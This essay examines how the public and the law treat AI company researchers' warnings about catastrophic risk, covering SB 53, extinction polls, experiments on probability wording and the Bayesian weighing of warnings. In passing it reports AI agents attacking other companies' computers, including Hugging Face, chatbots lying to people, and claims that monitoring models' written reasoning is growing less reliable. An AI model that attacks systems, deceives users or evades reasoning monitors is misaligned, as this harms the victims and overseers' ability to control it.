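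Suppose a researcher's frank post is worth $20,000 to Tarn because it impresses recruits. If a court would treat the post as Tarn's own, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $50 million. The expected cost is then $50,000, so Tarn forbids the post. The public might have learned something worth far more than that, but Tarn wouldn't share in the benefit. With the same odds and a maximum penalty of $1 million, as under SB 53, the expected cost is at most $1,000 and Tarn allows the post. Whether attribution leads a company to silence its researchers therefore depends heavily on how much the company could lose.

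Some evidence suggests that liability makes companies say less. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that excluding initial offerings from the protection for forecasts hurts investors by, in practice, "silencing nearly all public disclosure of management projections" in those offerings. A comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised the same worry about SB 53, arguing that its ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

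SB 53 partly deals with that worry, because a large developer can't stay completely silent. Each time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The developer could still stop its executives from discussing the subject in interviews, and it has no duty to estimate the danger from systems that don't exist yet.

In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar objection. It saw no sign that liability for misleading facts had made companies disclose less, and noted that sellers have "strong economic incentives" to talk about what they sell. This is a good answer for claims that help sell something, but it is less convincing for a researcher's fear of human extinction, which most companies would be content not to publicize. Anthropic may be a partial exception because it expects to profit from its reputation for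 care.

Whistleblower law can protect employees who speak up when their company wants them quiet, and some of the protections in SB 53 are strong. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, which would make it harder for directors to claim later that nobody had told them.

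But the chapter protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger might qualify. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. Late amendments removed contractors from the chapter's protection, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that critics complained such changes had weakened the safeguards.

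The new protections also cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press or the public. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". A hidden test result showing that a model can help build a biological weapon could meet that standard, but a personal estimate that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade probably could not, because it describes no specific danger from the company's current activities.

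SB 53's whistleblower rules do not answer the objection that stricter attribution would threaten employees' speech. The rules help employees give the authorities evidence of wrongdoing, but the threatened speech is mostly opinion that employees share publicly. Legislators could protect that speech separately, by forbidding companies to punish staff for stating honest views about catastrophic risk without revealing secrets. But it would be unfair to hold a company legally responsible for those views while forbidding it to restrain them.

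A better rule would leave personal posts alone. If an employee with relevant expertise made a serious claim about catastrophic risk, a regulator could ask the company whether it accepted the claim, rejected it or had no agreed view. Having no agreed view would be an acceptable answer if true, and the regulator could ask for a poll of senior staff to check. The company would be accountable only for its own reply. It might still pressure researchers not to make such claims, so the rule would need some protection against retaliation.

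## What the public can learn from unendorsed warnings

People who hear a company's warning have to decide how much of it to believe, whether or not a court would attribute it to the company. By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters they worried that AI could threaten human survival. The polls are much weaker evidence of how likely people think a catastrophe is, and almost no evidence of whether the companies' warnings persuaded them.

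### How many Americans fear extinction?

Pollsters get very different answers depending on how they ask. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The highest figure, 73%, measures concern and comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

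| When | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

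Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call the risk moderate and feel very concerned, but would not call extinction likely. She would count among the worried in both September polls but not in the other two. So the table can't show that fear of extinction rose between June and September.

Reports of these polls often make the answers sound firmer than they are. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the research website Our World in Data, took the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a fair inference, but the 73% could include people who think the risk is one in a million. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called a majority "terrified" even though it includes everyone who chose "moderate" in the Politico poll.

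Fear of extinction also seems to have little effect on what voters care about most. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought AI would probably end humanity, but about a quarter of all voters thought so and did not name AI as one of their top two issues. This means roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. Those who expected extinction but did not name AI may not have meant their answer literally, or they may have thought politicians could do nothing about it.

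The polls agree more closely on less extreme questions. Roser compared five differently worded national surveys from 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. In a June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Roser used only surveys that had recruited people at random, because polls of volunteers can be very inaccurate. One poll of volunteers found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while a survey that asked a random sample the same question found 3%. YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of volunteers, so its figures deserve a little more caution than Quinnipiac's.

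Poll results on what companies should do depend just as much on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of the people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

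### Did the September warnings change opinion?

Axios reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed on the evening of 8 September, had more than 110 million views within days. If it frightened people who had been relaxed about AI, polls from before and after that date should differ.

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question in March and September. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In September the figures were 53% and 34%. The March poll had 1,397 respondents, and with samples of that size a change of less than about four points could easily be chance. But the question is about daily life, so someone who had begun to fear extinction since March might still have given the same answer.

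Polls on the speed of AI development show a similar pattern. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) recorded 71% in May. A month after the warnings, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The three polls used different samples and wording, so they could miss a modest change in either direction, but they probably would have shown a large one.

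Public concern about AI was already growing before the Anthropic researchers' September posts, which makes it hard to attribute a later rise to them. In a Gallup (2026) survey carried out in May, 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a later poll, from 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

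Worry about AI has also diverged along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023. The figures are now 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings from AI executives, but they may have heard different accounts of those warnings or listened to different politicians. President Trump, for example, has dismissed fears of extinction.

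Even a sharp rise in public fear in mid-September would not have shown how much of it was due to what companies or their staff said. News of OpenAI's agents attacking other companies' computers was still coming out. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, the day before the Politico poll began, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Landymore concluded from that poll that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying". But people may have formed the same fear from films, chatbots that lied to them or the news about the agents, and no pollster had a comparison group of similar Americans who had not heard the executives.

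When Politico asked people about the warnings, about half thought AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity really believed it, and 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem powerful or important. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, because someone can believe that an executive is frightened and still not trust him to do anything about it. But when a chief executive gives a warning, his audience already disagrees about why he is giving it.

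### What experiments have found

Unlike polls, experiments can measure how a message affects people, because researchers decide who sees it. Two lines of research are relevant to AI warnings, one on vague words and the other on fear of extinction.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a numerical meaning to each probability word it uses. In its 2007 report, for example, "very likely" meant a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" a chance below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 people sentences from the report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some participants saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range next to the word in the sentence.

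People read the IPCC's probability terms, such as "very likely", as less extreme than the panel intended, even when they had the table that defines the terms numerically. They came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers were in the sentence. Budescu and colleagues repeated the work with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, and reported in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) that readers everywhere interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended.

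This matters for AI companies because most of their hedges, such as "plausible" and "potentially catastrophic", have no agreed meaning or published definition. If readers interpret vague words as probabilities closer to 50%, they will overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical AI developer, calls a disaster "very unlikely" and means a 1% chance. Readers might take it to mean 15%, so a company that avoids numbers to keep from alarming people could alarm them more. The climate findings may not apply exactly to AI, because climate scientists were describing familiar events, such as heatwaves, and nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

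Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were generally much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

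At least in the short term, worrying about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about other harms from AI. But Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of people who had just read some headlines, and a legislature has limited time. Senators who spend a month on superintelligence might spend less time on discrimination by hiring software, even if their constituents want them to deal with both.

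A warning without an argument may not persuade many people. In the first round of research described in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), Engagious told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks because others had warned about them. The firm concluded that this had not made a plausible case. Respondents supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that people can want safety rules for more ordinary reasons.

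None of these researchers tested whether it matters who gives the warning, which is the most important question about unendorsed claims. An inexpensive experiment could settle part of it. Researchers could split 4,000 adults into four equal groups and show them all the sentence "There is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." They would tell one group that Tarn published it as its official view, another that a Tarn researcher posted it in a personal capacity, and a third that it came from a university scientist with no ties to the industry. The fourth group would see no source. Everyone would then estimate the chance of extinction. With 1,000 people in each group, the researchers could detect a difference of about five percentage points in the share who put the risk above 10%.

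The researchers should also ask participants whether they think Tarn accepts the claim. If most people who saw the personal post answered yes, the lack of endorsement would protect Tarn, but the public would learn nothing from it. If most answered no, it would at least keep them from attributing one employee's view to the company.

### Why would anyone warn about their own product?

The simplest explanation is that the people who give these warnings mean them, and about half of Americans believe they do. Coxon had no obvious commercial reason to give up his Anthropic shares, and Hubinger had none to publish a number that his employer had avoided. In 2023, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the industry, asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders took extinction seriously. He quoted the reply in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*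 in late 2024: "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." The reply is only modest evidence, because the employee was anonymous and worked in the industry.

Others think the warnings are marketing, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous gaffe or a calculated use of fear before Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic's mild response fits better with a post it had not planned. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims about language models, argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that unreliable systems can do great harm if enough people use them, whether or not anything smarter than a human is on the way. On that view, a company that warns about superintelligence draws attention to how capable its products might become, when the danger lies partly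 in how badly they work now. The attack on Hugging Face supports part of his argument, since the agents that carried it out were not superintelligent.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Frightened legislators might demand safety tests that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford and a start-up can't. Yann LeCun has made a similar argument about open models, whose weights anyone can download. If legislators decide that such models are too dangerous to release, he argues, a few companies with closed models will control the technology. He had his own interest when he began making this argument, because he worked for Meta, which was then giving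 its models away.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has argued that speculation about future superintelligence distracts people from the companies that control AI today and from the workers and citizens it already harms. Hoes and Gilardi's results answer only part of her objection, because it is about power. People can stay worried about surveillance and still accept that AI executives should lead the discussion of what to do. *Open (For Business)* (2023), which Whittaker wrote with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, argues that OpenAI gains when it calls open release of powerful models dangerous, because the claim emphasises how powerful its own models are. The paper also points out that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was lobbying at the same time for open-source software to be exempt from regulation. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, so it stood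 to benefit from both arguments.

Lovely replied that if fear of extinction served the interests of big technology companies, their leaders would be spreading it, but most of them play it down. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current leader of a large technology company who had said explicitly that AI was an existential risk. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely also recounted a 2014 meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, apparently because Zuckerberg feared that politicians would see companies like Facebook as dangerous.

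Lovely offers strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that particular companies gain from warnings. Nvidia sells chips to every developer and doesn't need to convince anyone that one model is more powerful than another. Microsoft sells software to offices, whose managers want reassurance. A young AI company competing for researchers who care about safety has different incentives, and Amodei has acknowledged that a reputation for responsibility helped Anthropic recruit. Lovely thought that by 2024 AI companies no longer needed frightening stories to attract money or engineers, if they ever had.

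He also pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A company that used fear to obtain regulation would be expected to welcome such a bill. But it might have preferred a federal law it could help write, so opposing one bill doesn't rule out Sacks's explanation. Nor does supporting a bill prove it, since someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want regulation. To tell these motives apart, critics would need to look at details such as whether a company supports rules that burden it more than its smaller rivals.

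A company, or even one person, can have several motives for giving a warning, but none of them determines whether the warning is true. A locksmith profits when people fear burglary, and the risk of burglary may still be real. Readers need to know how likely the speaker would have been to give the same warning if the danger were not serious.

### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger, meaning at least a 5% chance of human extinction within 20 years. She can picture this as 100 equally likely worlds, with the danger being serious in 20 of them. She then reads a warning in an essay by Tarn's chief executive.

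She thinks such an essay would appear in 16 of the 20 dangerous worlds, because an executive who saw serious danger would usually mention it. It would also appear in 32 of the other 80, since essays are easy to write and some executives are mistaken or looking for attention. The essay is therefore twice as likely to appear if the danger is serious (80% versus 40%). Since it has appeared, she is in one of those 48 worlds. The danger is serious in 16 of them, so her estimate should rise from 20% to 33%.

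Suppose instead that the warning required a sacrifice, such as resigning and giving up a large sum of money. Such warnings are rarer in all worlds, but she thinks they are especially rare when there is little to fear. If they would appear in 10 of the 20 dangerous worlds and 8 of the other 80, the warning is five times as likely when the danger is serious, and her estimate should rise to 56%.

| Kind of warning | Appears where danger is serious (20 worlds) | Appears where it is not (80 worlds) | Her new estimate |
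|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker would give it whatever the truth | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Twice as likely if the danger is serious | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| Five times as likely, because it was costly | 10 | 8 | 56% |

The top row is the extreme form of both the marketing explanation and cheap talk. Such a warning gives her no reason to raise or lower her estimate. People who conclude that AI must be safe because a warning has a marketing motive make the opposite mistake from people who believe every warning.

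Resigning to give a warning is better evidence that the speaker is sincere than that he is right. Coxon was plainly frightened, but some people would have become just as frightened, and resigned, even if the danger were small. A reader who treats such a warning as five times as likely if the danger is large as if it is small has to assume that the speaker knows something about the danger. Coxon's three years in pretraining give that assumption some support. For a frightened employee in the accounts department, the warning might be about equally likely in either case.

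If a warning raises a reader's estimate of the danger, its absence should lower it. The danger is serious in only 4 of the 52 worlds where the chief executive's essay doesn't appear, so without the essay her estimate should fall to about 8%. This reasoning works only if she would have noticed the essay and the executive was free to write it. When a company's lawyers forbid discussion of the subject before a share sale, she can infer much less from silence.

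Three newspapers then report the essay. The original warning was twice as likely to appear if the danger was serious as if it was not, and the reader treats the three reports as three separate warnings of that strength. She doubles her starting odds of 1 to 4 three times and gets 8 to 4, or 67%. This is wrong, because once the essay existed, the newspapers would have reported it whether or not its author was right. All three reports rest on one person's judgement, so she should double the odds only once, to 2 to 4, or 33%.

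It is easy to mistake repeated coverage of one warning for independent evidence. SmarterArticles lists CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios among the outlets that carried Hubinger's estimate. A reader who started at 20% and doubled the odds for each of those four would reach 80% based on a single post.

When colleagues give the same warning, each additional one adds some evidence, but less than an independent warning would. People at the same company see the same test results and discuss them with each other, and people already worried about AI are more likely to work on AI safety. Suppose the first warning from Tarn doubles the odds, and each of two further warnings from the same team multiplies them by only 1.2. Her estimate rises to 42%, compared with the 67% that three independent warnings would justify. The same caution applies to hundreds of signatures on an open letter, though a letter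 signed by critics of the industry as well as its employees provides more independent support than one signed only by employees.

These ratios are invented, and nobody can look up the true ones. People who disagree about AI companies' motives will choose different ratios and draw different conclusions from the same warning, even if they all reason well. Someone who thought a warning was only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real would raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to 23%. So a company that wants the public to take a true warning seriously has to issue one that it would be unlikely to publish if it were false.

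### What would make warnings more informative

A reader who doesn't know whose claim she is reading can't judge how much it should change her estimate of the danger. If she thinks a company's directors have examined the evidence and accepted legal responsibility for the claim, she might consider them five times as likely to make it if the danger is serious as if it isn't. If she thinks it is one researcher's guess, she might consider it only twice as likely. Two careful readers who both start at 20% could therefore end up at 56% and 33% after attributing the same sentence differently. A headline such as "AI could kill everyone, Anthropic warns" encourages the first reading. A more accurate one would be "Anthropic team leader personally puts risk of human extinction by 2036 above 10%", with a line underneath saying that the company has given no figure.

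An endorsement by the company would add evidence only if the company did its own checking. If Tarn's directors read their researcher's post and announced that they agreed, they would lend his judgement their authority but no new evidence. If they had first polled 50 senior staff and compared the answers with the results of internal tests, outsiders would learn much more from the endorsement than from the post. Tarn could help even by rejecting the estimate, if it explained why.

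The speaker also has to define the outcome and the period. Axios set Amodei's 25%, which covers more than extinction, beside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction. A reader who averaged the two would not have a valid estimate of either outcome. The period matters as much, because a 10% chance of extinction is about 1% a year if spread over ten years but about 0.2% a year over 50. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know which period an expert meant.

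Budescu and colleagues found that numbers help readers most when they appear in the same sentence as the probability words they define. A company that writes "unlikely (a 2–10% chance)" would give readers a more accurate idea of its view than one that writes only "unlikely" or defines the word in a glossary at the back of the report.

Readers don't have to trust a speaker as much when a warning comes with reasons they can check. Jakub Pachocki gave three reasons why monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable, and researchers who distrust OpenAI can look for the same effects in models whose weights are public. If they find those effects, his motives no longer matter. The message that Engagious tested fell short, perhaps because it cited warnings when people wanted to know why they should believe them.

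Journalists can prevent double counting by naming the original source and what the sources have in common. "Three Anthropic researchers, two of whom were responding to the first" is more useful than "a growing number of experts". Companies that cite their own staff could likewise state whether the company has independent grounds for agreeing.

Nobody can test how well calibrated people are about extinction, because that would require many similar worlds and survivors to record the outcomes. Readers can still check the same speakers' nearer-term forecasts. If AI is still nowhere near able to take over the internet in September 2027, when Amodei's forecast falls due, readers should give his next warning less weight, and if it is close, they should give it more.
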